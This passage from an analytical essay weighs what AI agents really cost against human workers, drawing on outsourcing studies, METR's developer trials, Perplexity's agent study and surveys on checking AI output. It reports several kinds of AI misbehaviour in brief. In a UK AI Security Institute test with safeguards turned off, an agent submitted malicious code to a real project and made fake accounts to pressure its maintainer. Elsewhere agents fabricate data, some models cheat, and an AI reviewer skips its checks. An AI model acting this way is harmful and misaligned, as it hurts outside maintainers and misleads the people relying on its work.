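If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three escaped defects per 100 tasks, it breaks even when each escaped defect takes 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with. The tool is worth using if a defect takes less time than that, no matter who deals with it. A researcher can publish this break-even figure without knowing what a defect costs, and each buyer can compare it with their own stakes.

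Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants using GPT-4. The researchers chose one task because it looked like ordinary consulting work but lay just outside what the model could do well. Consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
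| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 with prompting overview | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 47 minutes |

The group with the overview saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks, so the saving disappears if each extra wrong answer loses about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245). Redoing the task by hand takes about 38 minutes. Even if someone caught every wrong answer immediately, before anyone acted on it, and redid the task correctly at the usual pace, using GPT-4 would save only about two minutes per task. If a client acted on the wrong recommendation, the loss would surely exceed 47 minutes.

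The working paper appeared in 2023, although the journal article is from 2026, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4. The researchers also picked the task to expose a weakness. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants took 25% less time and produced better work. Forecasts therefore shouldn't use the 24.5 points as the error rate of AI-assisted consulting. The experiment does show how a 30% time saving can be worth almost nothing, and newer models can still produce the same pattern on tasks just beyond their abilities.

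In the running example, an accepted job with the human check costs about $58 less than the human worker's $100, before counting escapes. Since 9.1% of accepted jobs are bad, the break-even cost of an escape is $640. With the automatic check, it is $407. At $500 per escape, the agent is therefore cheaper than the human worker if a person checks its work, but more expensive if the check is automatic.

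### Trusting the agent too much

One way to end up with faster and worse work is to believe that the agent makes fewer mistakes than it does. Lijo's model of checking gives the cost of this error. Suppose a reviewer thinks errors are m times rarer than they are, but still checks to some extent, and k is the average number of minutes needed to find a defect. Compared with a reviewer who knows the true error rate, the expected loss per draft, including the later harm, is

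```
k × (m − 1 − ln m)
```

With k = 5 and a reviewer who underestimates errors tenfold, the loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. The reviewer still spends about 12 fewer minutes on the draft, because they do less checking and repair. If the reviewer overestimates errors tenfold, the loss is only 7 minutes. A buyer who is unsure how reliable an agent is should therefore lean toward more checking.

Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer of financial briefs also tested this. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the draft briefs, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. By the costs in its instructions, the misinformed reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft. The break-even defect cost was therefore about 95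 minutes per escaped error, but the instructions set that cost at 600 minutes.

Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In many reviews, it noted that nobody had verified the figure and then checked nothing itself. The test covers only one model and uses planted errors, but the result matters to anyone who plans to save on human checks by having one model review another.

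### Rare, large losses

Individual losses can vary widely around an average of $500 per escape. Boehm and Basili report that in nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. If losses from agents' escaped errors are similarly concentrated, a buyer's early experience will be a misleading guide to the average.

Suppose 99 out of 100 escapes cost $100 each and the other costs $40,100, so the average is still $500. A buyer who uses the automatic check will have seen about 50 escapes after 217 accepted jobs, and there is a 60% chance that none of them cost $40,100. In that case, the buyer would estimate the cost of an escape at $100, and the cost per accepted job at $29 with the automatic check and $51 with the human one. The buyer would therefore choose the automatic check, although the true cost per accepted job is $122 with the automatic check and $87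 with the human one.

The published estimates don't correct for this. Like GDPval's cost analysis, NIST's estimate leaves out catastrophic failures, such as those that kill people. Boehm and Basili recommend concentrating tests on high-risk situations. For agents' work, that would mean basing the amount of checking on the worst harm a job could plausibly cause, and using the cheap check only for jobs where even the worst error is easy to undo.

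Checking the result can't prevent harm that an agent does while it is working. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. These conditions are far from ordinary office work, but the test shows that an attempt can affect people outside the job whether or not the buyer accepts the result.

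To account for such harm, a buyer has to add its expected cost to every attempt, including the rejected ones. If one attempt in 1,000 did $10,000 of damage, each attempt would cost $10 more. With the human check, the cost per accepted job would rise from $87 to $105, making the agent more expensive than the human. Reviewing the finished work more carefully wouldn't reduce that $10. Restricting the agent's access or having someone watch it while it works might reduce it, but both cost money.

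## Specification and supervision: evidence from software outsourcing

Long before AI agents, companies replaced expensive software workers with cheaper ones in lower-wage countries. Smite and Van Solingen note in *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?* that a company looking only at salaries could hope to cut its costs by up to 90%. A buyer who divides a model's price by its success rate could hope for similar savings, because that calculation also leaves out the buyer's own work. Clients' experience of outsourcing is therefore useful evidence on the cost of specifying and supervising delegated work, which is $15 a job in the running example.

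### Why work costs more than its price

Someone who hands over a job has to explain what they want but can't explain all of it. A request for a billing system may list every discount but not mention that one large customer always pays late and must never get an automatic reminder. An employee of ten years knows this, but a contractor finds out only when the customer complains.

Transaction costs are the costs of arranging an exchange, including finding a supplier, agreeing on the work, checking the result and settling disputes. Ronald Coase introduced the idea in 1937 to explain why companies exist. If arranging each task with an outsider cost nothing, a company would have little reason to employ anyone.

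In Coase's terms, a vendor's fees are production costs and the hidden costs of outsourcing are transaction costs. Barthélemy looked for these hidden costs in a survey of 50 companies, reported in *The Hidden Costs of IT Outsourcing*, a 2001 article in the MIT Sloan Management Review. About 14% of the outsourcing operations counted as failures. The companies said they believed they understood all the major costs when they signed their agreements, but Barthélemy found that they were largely unaware of some, such as the cost of moving work to a new vendor, and so did little to reduce them.

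The principal-agent problem also adds costs. A principal relies on an agent, usually a person or a company, whose effort is partly hidden and whose interests differ from the principal's. A contractor on a fixed price gains by skimping on whatever the client won't notice, and one on an hourly rate gains by working slowly. The client can watch more closely or tie payment to results, but both cost money.

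A well-intentioned contractor can still deliver the wrong thing because the client knows something the contractor doesn't, and better incentives won't fix that.

### Six projects sent to India

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, tried to find out which of these problems costs clients more. They studied six projects at one financial services company based in Germany and interviewed 27 people, including managers, team members and vendor staff. They defined extra costs as the time, effort and resources that the client spends beyond its payments to the vendor. The client incurred these costs in four activities: specifying and designing the software, transferring knowledge to the vendor, coordinating the work, and controlling its quality.

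| Project | Need for knowledge specific to the client | Client's extra costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilding the main current-account system | High | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate payments | High | High |
| Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a heavily customized payment package | Medium | Medium to high |
| Maintaining two applications for corporate customers | Medium | Low |
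| Building a web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The current-account system was almost 30 years old. Only a few people understood it, and it contained business rules that the business unit had forgotten. The company had expected the vendor to do 60% of the work, but one manager said the vendor ended up doing 30%. On the billing project, the client took back everything except the programming. The maintenance project with low extra costs consisted mostly of standard upgrades, and another outside company had done the work before.

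When a vendor doesn't know the client's business well enough, the client can teach the vendor or write a specification so detailed that the vendor doesn't need to understand the business. Both take time from the people who know the business best. Checking the vendor's work can take just as much time. On the current-account project, the client's staff built their own technical version to judge whether the vendor's was right.

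Dibbern and colleagues found little sign that vendors were exploiting their clients. The vendors' staff tried hard, but the software was often poor because they didn't understand what the client needed. The main exception to the finding on exploitation was staffing, where vendors assigned many recent graduates, didn't warn the client about high turnover, and left the client's employees to explain the same things repeatedly.

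The ratings in the table rest on interviews, because the company hadn't recorded how many hours its own staff spent supporting the vendors. One project manager said that nobody had looked at the business case again after writing it. Dibbern and colleagues also chose the projects to include both high and low extra costs, so the sample can't show how common high costs are. A company that buys AI agents could have the same gap in its records, because it gets an exact bill for tokens but none for the hours its employees spend writing instructions and reading results.

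### Waiting for other people

Delegating work can delay it. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus examined every software change that two departments of the telecoms company Lucent made between July 1997 and July 1999. One department had sites in Britain, Germany and India, and the other in the United States and Ireland.

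| | Changes studied | Average time at one site | Average time across sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First department | 2,227 | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Second department | 4,974 | 7 days | 18 days |

In both departments, changes that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as changes at a single site, and this wasn't because they were larger. Work across sites involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. Once Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for the number of people working on a change, its size and other factors, the number of sites no longer made a significant difference.

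A survey in the first department suggests how this happens. People waited for information or a decision from their own site about as often as from another site, roughly twice a month. The wait averaged 0.9 days for their own site and 2.4 days for another. They also found it harder to work out whom to ask at other sites.

Nearly all of these people worked for the same company, so conflicts between a client and a vendor can't explain much of the delay. But the figures measure calendar time, and a change that takes 12.7 days instead of five may not take more hours of paid work.

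### Did outsourcing pay?

Dibbern and colleagues cite earlier reports that offshoring saved between 20% and 50%, and others that about half of offshore projects saved nothing or raised costs. *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen et al., 2012) provides a larger and more encouraging sample, from a survey of 183 American and European companies about 531 cases in which they had moved work abroad, such as IT, call centers or engineering. In about half of these cases, the company used an outside supplier, and in the rest it set up its own foreign operation.

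The companies reported their expected and actual savings as a share of total costs. Savings matched expectations in 52% of cases, fell short by no more than 10 percentage points in another 27%, and fell short by more in the remaining 21%. The average shortfall was 6.7 points, so a company that expected to save 30% would have saved about 23%, which is still a substantial saving.

Larsen et al. removed the few cases in which savings exceeded expectations, so the true average shortfall was smaller than reported. But the savings are the companies' own estimates. If other companies also fail to record the hours their employees spend helping a vendor, their reported savings are too high.

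Savings from outsourced work fell short of expectations by 7.9 points on average, compared with 5.3 for work kept in-house. Actual savings were about the same, but companies had expected more from outsourcing. Among the outsourced cases, shortfalls were larger for complex tasks and tasks that depended heavily on the client's other operations, and smaller for standardized services. This fits what Dibbern and colleagues found in their interviews.

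Companies that outsource for years can also learn from a bad estimate. In the full sample, projects that had been running longer had smaller shortfalls, though managers may have forgotten what they originally expected.

### Hiring freelancers

Much of the work people now give to agents is smaller than these corporate projects and closer to freelance work. Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* analyzed 785,325 projects from 2001 to 2012 on vWorker, a website where clients hired programmers, usually in another country. The average price was $146. About 14% of the projects failed, meaning that they were cancelled after they started or the client rated the work as poor or worse.

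Jørgensen fitted a statistical model to the projects up to 2008, using only facts that a client could know at the start. The most important was whether the client and the programmer had worked together before. If they had, the odds of failure were 83% lower. Some of this must be selection, since clients return to people who did well. A low failure rate on the client's past projects roughly halved the odds of failure, almost as large an effect as a low rate on the programmer's. Some clients may simply post easier jobs, but the result is also consistent with some clients being better at describing and managing work. A tenfold increase in price doubled the odds of failure, while the distance between client and programmer made hardly any difference.

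It is also hard to tell in advance who will do good work. Jørgensen's *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing* describes an experiment in which six providers from the same website built the same small database system. All six had excellent ratings and suitable experience.

| Provider | Price | Hours worked | Errors in acceptance tests | Major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
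| A | $412 | 29 | 20 | 4 |
| B | $799 | 84 | 36 | 13 |
| C | $1,250 | 187 | 25 | 7 |
| D | $2,177 | 242 | 30 | 7 |
| E | $5,177 | 527 | 40 | 16 |
| F | $5,684 | 474 | 27 | 5 |

The cheapest provider did the best work in the least time, but Jørgensen writes that a cautious client would probably have avoided such a low bid. Low bids are riskier on average.

Suppliers that charge similar prices can also need very different amounts of help. Jørgensen describes a telecoms company that gave two similar projects to two providers with similar bids. One delivered everything on time. The other delivered about 70% of its order and cost about 1.5 times as much as the first, including the cost of managing, supporting and reviewing the work. It was therefore more than twice as expensive per unit of working software.

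Jørgensen's remedy is to pay several providers to do a sample of the work and then hire the best one. None of the first 176 projects on vWorker that used such trials failed, although about 25 would have failed at the usual rate. But the clients who chose to run trials may have been unusually careful. Jørgensen and Grov (2021) later invited 57 well-rated freelancers to do a two-hour trial task; 36 did acceptable work, and 16 went on to complete a project. The trial may have kept out people without the necessary skills, but among those hired, trial results largely failed to predict performance on the project. Two hours may have been too short, since Jørgensen had earlier advised trials of at least one or two weeks.

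### Are AI agents like contractors?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. Kwa and colleagues also found that AI agents did worse on these problems than expected when difficulty was measured by the maintainers' times, but that the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times.

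This suggests that missing context holds agents back much as it holds back a skilled outsider. The sample was small and the agents date from early 2025, so the exact ratio may no longer apply. If it still does, an agent that can do a week of a contractor's work can do only about two to eight hours of a maintainer's work.

Incomplete specifications also hinder agents. The project manager on the old payment platform that Dibbern and colleagues studied guessed that 60% of the relevant knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads. An agent can read the written part far faster than a contractor can, but someone still has to recognize what else it needs to know and tell it.

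Other differences between agents and contractors affect the costs in both directions.

The agent has the advantage in speed and retries. It can work at any hour, and a buyer can discard a $3 attempt without a dispute. But each retry needs another check, and the work still stops when the agent needs an answer from a person. If delegating to agents adds one person to write the instructions and another to review the result, Herbsleb and Mockus's findings suggest that some of the time saved will be spent waiting for those people.

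A buyer who uses a model avoids the mid-project turnover that annoyed the German company. However, AI developers replace their models every few months, and the buyer then has to find out what the new one does badly. The buyer can at least test it on dozens of old jobs, which would be very expensive with freelancers.

Learning is harder to compare. A contractor who has done ten jobs for a client needs less explanation for the eleventh. An agent usually starts each job knowing only what is in its instructions and the files it can read. The buyer can give the agent notes to use in every later run, but somebody has to write them and keep them accurate.

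The cost of specification per job therefore depends on how often the job recurs. Suppose a set of notes costs $500 to write, and each job then needs another $10 of instructions and supervision. The total is $15 a job over 100 jobs, as in the running example, but $110 a job over five, which is more than the human charges for the work.

Contractors can also share the buyer's risk. On vWorker, clients didn't have to pay for work that was too poor, while an AI developer charges for tokens even when the result is bad. A refund would save the buyer little, since an attempt costs only $3. A promise to pay for escaped defects would be worth much more, because these cost the buyer $45 per accepted job when a human checks the work.

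Dibbern and colleagues found that honest misunderstandings cost clients more than bad faith did. This may not hold for agents, since some models cheat often, and buyers of those models face both misunderstandings and cheating.

### What the human really costs

With the human check and the cost of escaped defects, the agent in the running example costs $87 per accepted job. Specification and supervision bring the total to

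```
agent = ($3 + $20)/0.55 + $45 + $15 = $102
```

The agent now seems to cost slightly more than the human, who charges $100, but this comparison includes the full cost of delegating to the agent and only the fee for the human. People also need instructions, make mistakes and produce work that somebody has to check. GDPval's cost analysis also leaves out these costs of using people.

The evidence that people fail is strong. Each of the six systems in Jørgensen's experiment had at least four errors serious enough to prevent its release or leave it far from the specification. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. The skilled professionals METR used to time its tasks succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that take seconds. They succeeded in only about half of their attempts at longer tasks, but METR had encouraged them to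 abandon those if they were slow.

Suppose, then, that 90% of the human's work is sound, a little better than the 86% of vWorker projects that didn't fail. The human gets the same check and the same instructions as the agent. Out of 100 jobs, 90 are sound and pass, and one of the ten bad ones slips through, so

```
human = ($100 + $20)/0.91 + $5 + $15 = $152
```

The agent therefore costs 67% as much as the human, compared with 6% on price per success alone.

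The result depends on how reliable the human is. An employer might save money by not checking a very reliable person, so the last column compares the agent with the cheaper human option.

| Share of human work that is sound | Human, checked | Human, unchecked | Agent's cost as a share of the cheaper option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $135 | $115 | 89% |
| 95% | $143 | $140 | 73% |
| 90% | $152 | $165 | 67% |
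| 86% | $160 | $185 | 64% |
| 62% | $226 | $305 | 45% |

The bottom row matches the 38% failure rate that Jørgensen found among vWorker projects that cost more than $1,000 and had at least two bidders. Even a human who never makes a mistake costs more than the agent here, if both need $15 of instructions and supervision. The agent is no longer cheaper than the 90% reliable human if it needs more than $65 of instructions and supervision while the human still needs $15. That could easily happen on work as specific to the client as the German bank's current-account system.

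The $152 somewhat overstates the human's cost, because it includes a full $100 payment for every rejected job. Under vWorker's rules, the buyer would pay only for accepted work, and the human would cost $142.

A more important assumption behind the $102 figure, that every retry has the same 50% chance of success, favors the agent. On the earlier workload where half the jobs always fail, the best plan is still to check one attempt and give rejected jobs to the human. This costs $125 per job, including the human's own checks and mistakes, or 82% of what the human costs. If the human needs new instructions for each rejected job, the cost rises to $132, or 86%.

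The choice of human matters even more. If the $100 is a contractor's price and a staff member can do the job 5 to 18 times as fast at the same hourly rate, as METR's maintainers could, the staff member's work costs between $6 and $20. Even with the same instructions, checking and error rate as the contractor, the total is only $49 to $64, well below the agent's $102. Instructing the agent and checking its attempts takes about $51 of somebody's time per accepted job. A maintainer would therefore finish sooner by doing the job than by delegating it, unless they could also brief and check the agent several times as fast as the example assumes.

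## Whole costs measured at work

The totals in the running example add up separate costs, so a mistake in any one of them changes the answer. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by timing people on whole jobs, with and without AI. This time includes writing instructions, reading results and fixing them, so researchers don't have to estimate each part separately. It doesn't include the cost of errors that people miss or the price of the computing.

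### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known study of this kind is a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on and forecast how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

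The developers believed that AI had made them faster. Their estimates of its effect were off by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time. They were also free to ignore the tools on any issue, so access to AI should hardly ever have slowed down a developer who knew when it helps.

That same spring, Kwa and colleagues, also at METR, found that most successful agent runs cost less than 10% of what an expert would. Both results can be right because the trial counted all of the developers' time, on code they knew well, and a developer can take longer to finish a job with an agent that costs almost nothing to run.

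The size of the slowdown depends on how the analyst averages. METR averaged proportional changes, which gives a short task as much weight as a long one. Suppose AI doubles the time for a 10-minute task and cuts a 100-minute task to 80 minutes. The geometric mean of the two changes is a 26% increase, but the total time falls from 110 minutes to 100. Lijo compared total hours in METR's data and found a 24% slowdown. Employers pay for hours, so 24% is the better figure for comparing costs.

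Neither figure is precise. Lijo's 95% interval for the 19%, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from just below zero to 42%. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues.

We can also tell very little from the average about how often AI helped. Each issue was done once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%. If the true figure were 82%, AI would have lost a great deal of time on the other issues, and learning when not to use it would be very valuable to a buyer.

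### The follow-up with newer tools

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

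By total hours, Lijo puts the returning developers' saving at 25%, though with so few people not much follows from the difference.

METR calls these results an unreliable signal and thinks the true saving is probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting issues that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

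Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the saving. Suppose a developer submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. The measured saving would be 4%, but the saving over all eleven tasks would be 47%. But the 20 hours is a developer's guess, and developers in the first trial guessed badly.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, or large, open-ended tasks that were hard to write up.

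Agents also make time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and weren't sure how many hours to record for the task. Some said the finished work differed in quality, or that they wrote more tests and documentation under one condition than the other. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

An 18% saving is a speedup of about 1.2, near the bottom of the 1.12 to 3.56 range that GDPval's figures imply for GPT-5, a model from the same period. If savings were larger on the missing tasks, the true speedup is further up that range. The agreement is only rough because the work is different. An agent that costs 3% of the human price would suggest a saving of more than thirtyfold, but nothing in either trial comes close to that. Agents have improved a great deal since late 2025, and a trial of current ones could well find much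 larger savings.

### Getting help and handing work over

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents working alone cost 90.4–96.2% less than the average worker and finished 88.3–96.6% faster, but their work was worse, and they sometimes fabricated data or misused tools.

Some of the workers used AI themselves. They worked 24.3% more efficiently when it helped with steps of their usual process, but 17.7% slower when they had it automate the work, mainly because they spent time checking and debugging. At that slower pace, a job that normally costs $100 in wages would cost about $118, plus the price of the AI, even though the agent alone cost only 4–10% as much as the worker.

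These differences are weaker evidence than METR's. Workers apparently chose how to use AI, so those who automated may have had different tasks or skills from those who didn't. Only a quarter of the workers' activities involved AI, and the models are from 2025.

Some experts report much better results with a specialized agent. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) collected 96 feedback records from experts who used an agent called ClinGeX to interpret patients' genetic data. The experts fully adopted the agent's conclusion in 70 cases, partly adopted it in 21 and did not adopt it in five. They said it saved them more than 15 minutes in 40 cases and 5 to 15 minutes in another 50. The savings were largest in the 22 difficult cases, 17 of which took at least 15 minutes less, but the experts adopted the agent's conclusions slightly less often in those cases.

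Specialists can probably check conclusions in their own field well, so delegation should produce savings in this setting. But the experts estimated the savings themselves, and some of the conclusions they adopted may be wrong.

### Perplexity's study of its own agent

The largest savings come from Perplexity, an AI search company. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared the company's agent, Computer, with its older question-answering product, Search. They estimate that a task takes 269 minutes for a person using Search and 36 minutes with Computer, which cuts time by 87% and cost by 94%.

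People tend to give an agent harder work than they give a search engine, which would distort a simple comparison. So Yang and colleagues found 10,000 pairs of nearly identical opening requests, one sent to each product, and compared what happened next.

They estimated the 269 minutes without timing anyone doing the work by hand. They assigned a human time to every action in each agent session that Search can't perform (5 minutes for a terminal command, 10 for editing a file, 15 for writing a new one) and added these up. For the agent, they counted its running time, 26 minutes on average, and assumed 10 minutes of human work per task for writing the request and reviewing the result. They then applied average American wages for each field and added $4–10 in model costs.

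As a check, a language model estimated the human time from the request alone, which gave 227 minutes and a cost saving of 93%. In interviews, 25 users estimated the speedup at between 5 and more than 300 times, with a median of about 25.

Yang and colleagues report that, on average, the assumed manual times could be 16 times too high, or oversight could take 260 minutes instead of 10, before the cost advantage disappeared. Margins this wide make it hard to believe that the agent saves nothing on tasks like these.

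The 94% saving is much less certain because it depends on the 10 minutes of human time. At $46 an hour, the study's wage for business tasks, 269 minutes of work costs $206, while the agent costs about $8 in human time plus the model. In GDPval, experts took 27% as long to review a result as to do the task. At that rate, review would take 73 minutes and the saving would fall to about 70%. If the manual times were also four times too high, it would be about 60%. Both savings are still large, but the agent would cost 30–40% as much as the human instead of 6%.

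The manual times may well be too high. They count the time a person would need to follow the same steps as the agent, which may run dozens of commands where an experienced person needs three. They also include all the work left after asking Search the same question, as if the person would have done it by hand. If someone wouldn't have spent four hours on the task, they still benefited from the agent but didn't save four hours' pay.

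Yang and colleagues inferred quality from the user's next message, counting complaints, corrections and repeated requests as dissatisfaction, and nobody audited the results. By this measure, 1.3% of Computer's responses caused meaningful dissatisfaction, compared with 2.9% of Search's. PPC Land points out in a critical review of the study that a user who accepts a polished but flawed result counts as satisfied. In the user studies of Magentic-UI, people accepted nearly half of the agent's wrong answers, so errors could be common even when complaints are rare. The cost estimate also doesn't account for results that users had to throw away.

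Users in the study worked outside their main occupation in 59% of Computer requests and 50% of Search requests. The study presents this as a benefit, and it probably is one, but it also gives some reason to expect missed errors, because people are worse at judging work in fields they don't know.

PPC Land also notes that three of the four authors work for Perplexity. They disclose most of the study's limits, including that the early users were mostly enthusiasts and paying subscribers. The study provides good evidence that its users save time, but only weak evidence of what percentage they save.

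### Time spent checking and correcting

*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association, describes a human cost of using AI called the "verification burden", which is the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and suitable. Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision-support systems at Georgia Tech, wrote the article and links the term to a paper for ICIS 2026, an information systems conference.

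Checking is burdensome partly because it has no obvious end. Writers can usually tell when a draft is good enough, but someone checking for errors doesn't know whether there are any, where they might be or what they would look like. Finding an error starts another round of correction and rechecking, and research that Feigh cites found that people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more work. Checking can also feel pointless when it finds nothing. Airport security screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones, and people who use reliable automation gradually become less watchful.

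If the same happens with AI, better agents will make people worse at checking, an effect the running example leaves out. When an agent is right 90% of the time and a human check catches 90% of bad work, an accepted job costs $31, including escaped defects but not specification and supervision. If the checker relaxes and catches only 54%, the rate in the third Magentic-UI study, the cost rises to $49. That is still less than the $87 for an agent that is right half the time, but the weaker checking cancels about a third of the saving from the better agent.

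Feigh cites productivity gains in office work alongside the slowdown METR found, and doesn't claim that AI always imposes a net cost. The article says the studies don't establish a universal verification tax.

Surveys give larger figures for correction time, but nearly all of these are self-reported. METR (2026) calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. For example, developers in METR's own study gave estimates that were off by 40 points.

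The most widely quoted survey is about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks professional but isn't good enough to use. According to Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, researchers from BetterUp and Stanford found that about 40% of American workers had received workslop, and that each case took a colleague around two hours to rework. They estimated the loss at about $9 million for a company of 10,000 people. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) gives this as a yearly figure.

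That is $900 per employee a year, or $75 a month. The median company that uses Ramp, a service for managing business spending, pays about $12 a month per employee for AI. If both figures were right for the same company, reworking bad AI output would cost it about six times as much as the AI. But the figures come from different samples, and the people surveyed answered from memory. The $9 million also doesn't subtract the cost of the poor work colleagues sent each other before AI.

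Much of this work falls on someone other than the person who saved the time. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that in the BetterUp and Stanford survey, 40% of workslop passed between peers, 18% went from employees to their managers, and 16% came from managers. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have at some point relied on its output without evaluating it. A study that timed only these employees would count the time they saved but not the colleague's two hours.

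### When the computing bill passes payroll

In all of these studies, the human's time costs about as much as the computing or more. Some companies report the opposite. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. His team works on deep learning, and the article doesn't separate the cost of training models from the cost of running agents. A team that trains models would have had a large computing bill before agents existed, so his remark is weak evidence of what it costs to replace people.

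*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a software engineer in Stockholm who probably spends more on Claude than they earn in salary. It also mentions heavy users with monthly bills above $150,000, some of whom were competing to use the most tokens. *'AI-pilled' firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* reports that the chief executive of Mercor, a startup, said the company spends more on tokens for internal agents than on its employees.

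Such companies are very unusual. In June 2026, Ramp (2026) reported monthly AI spending of $7,450 per employee for the top 1% of firms, $611 for the top 10% and $11.38 for the median firm. A typical American software engineer earns about $16,000 a month, so even the top 1% spend less than half that per employee. The July figures in PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* are almost the same.

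Ramp's figures probably overstate what companies spend on replacing their own staff's work. According to TechInformed, the figures include rented graphics processors and other infrastructure, which a company may use to build products for its customers. SemiAnalysis notes that Ramp's clients are more technology-minded than most firms. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee in all of 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

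Spending on coding agents is growing quickly, however. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that the median user's cost at a typical company rose from about $5 a month to $81 in ten months. Another 19 months of growth at that rate would take it past $16,000 a month. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, but that seems unlikely for most companies. A firm can accept a sixteenfold increase from $5 without much thought, but would want to see results before accepting one from $1,000.

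A large computing bill also doesn't show that agents are more expensive than people per job, because one employee may be running agents that do the work of several people. In the running example, an accepted job takes about $5 of computing and $51 of people's time for instructions and review. Computing would cost more than that time only if each attempt cost more than $28 instead of $3. A token bill larger than a company's payroll therefore suggests that either its attempts are expensive or its employees read only a small part of what the agents produce.

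### Costs that fall on outsiders

A company can also leave the checking to people it doesn't pay. Suppose the buyer in the running example sends every $3 attempt to an outsider, who does the $20 check. The cost per accepted job is still $42, but the buyer pays only about $5 of it. To the buyer, the agent looks almost as cheap as in a cost-per-success calculation, and sending twice as many attempts costs little.

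Software security has a version of this problem. AI models can now find flaws in open-source code much faster than maintainers, many of them volunteers, can deal with the reports. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Even at an hour each, reading and confirming those 4,866 reports would take almost two and a half years of full-time work, not counting the time to write fixes.

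These reports differ from workslop because a real flaw was dangerous before anyone reported it, and learning about it is valuable. Some maintainers may also have made fixes that the ledger doesn't yet show. But the cost of finding a flaw this way is a poor measure of the cost of removing it, because other people have to do most of the remaining work.

Scientific publishing has had to limit how much each researcher can submit for checking. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals review them, and moderators screen each submission. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

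Not all of the growth comes from AI, and some papers written with its help are surely good. But an author who can produce a paper in a few hours pays nothing for the moderator's time, and under the cap this is still true for the first two papers each month. The cap also delays researchers who write more than two papers a month without AI.

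## From task costs to forecasts of automation

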